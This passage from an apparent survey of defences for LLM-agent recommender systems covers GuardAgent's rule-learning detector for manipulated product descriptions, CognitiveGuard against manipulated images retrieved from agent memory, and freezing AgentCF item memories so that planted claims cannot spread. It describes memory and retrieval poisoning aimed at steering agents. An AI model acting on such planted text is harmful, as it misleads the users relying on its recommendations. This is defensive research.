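The guards above look for suspicious agents. A platform could also inspect a seller's text before any agent reads it. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language-model agent and no graph. The agent keeps written rules for recognising manipulated product descriptions. During training, it sees pairs of descriptions, one honest and one manipulated, and has to pick out the manipulated one. After enough mistakes, it compares them, works out which signs it missed or misread, and revises its rules.

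Yang and colleagues report that GuardAgent generalised better than existing detectors, which tended either to accept nearly everything or to raise too many false alarms. Its written rules also let staff see why it flagged a description. However, the training task always includes exactly one manipulated text, whereas an operator checking a new product usually has a single description that is probably honest. The method also needs correct feedback, because if the platform labels a successful manipulation as honest, GuardAgent may learn to accept others like it, much as GraphRfi did with mislabelled fake users.

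Inspecting descriptions could stop planted text from entering but couldn't remove it from an honest agent's memory, so it complements a graph-based guard. FRAUDAR, one of four defences that Hao and colleagues tested against their own attack, is less suitable for planted text because its score depends only on who interacted with what.

Some recommenders also store images that users upload. *Visual Inception* (2026) proposes CognitiveGuard, a two-stage defence against manipulated images that affect an agent's plans when the agent later retrieves them. The first stage cleans each image with a diffusion model, and the second checks whether the agent's reasoning stays consistent when circumstances change. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists robustness against these memory attacks as a topic for future research.

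### Keeping item memories fixed

A simpler measure would be to stop updating the item memories. If each item kept its original description, a user's planted claim could no longer pass to other users through the items they share. Zhang and colleagues tested this version of AgentCF, though their aim was to measure how much the item memories contribute to accuracy. NDCG@10 fell from 0.533 to 0.513 on the CD data and from 0.534 to 0.517 on the office products, a loss of 3% to 4%. On the CD data, the item the user actually chose ranked first among ten candidates for about 18 users in 100, down from 21.

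That is a modest loss for blocking one of the main ways planted text spreads, although the samples were small and nobody was attacking the system. Fixed descriptions wouldn't stop a seller from writing a misleading one, so the platform would still need to check the text. New items would also be unable to learn from established ones, a step that improved their rankings in Zhang and colleagues' tests.
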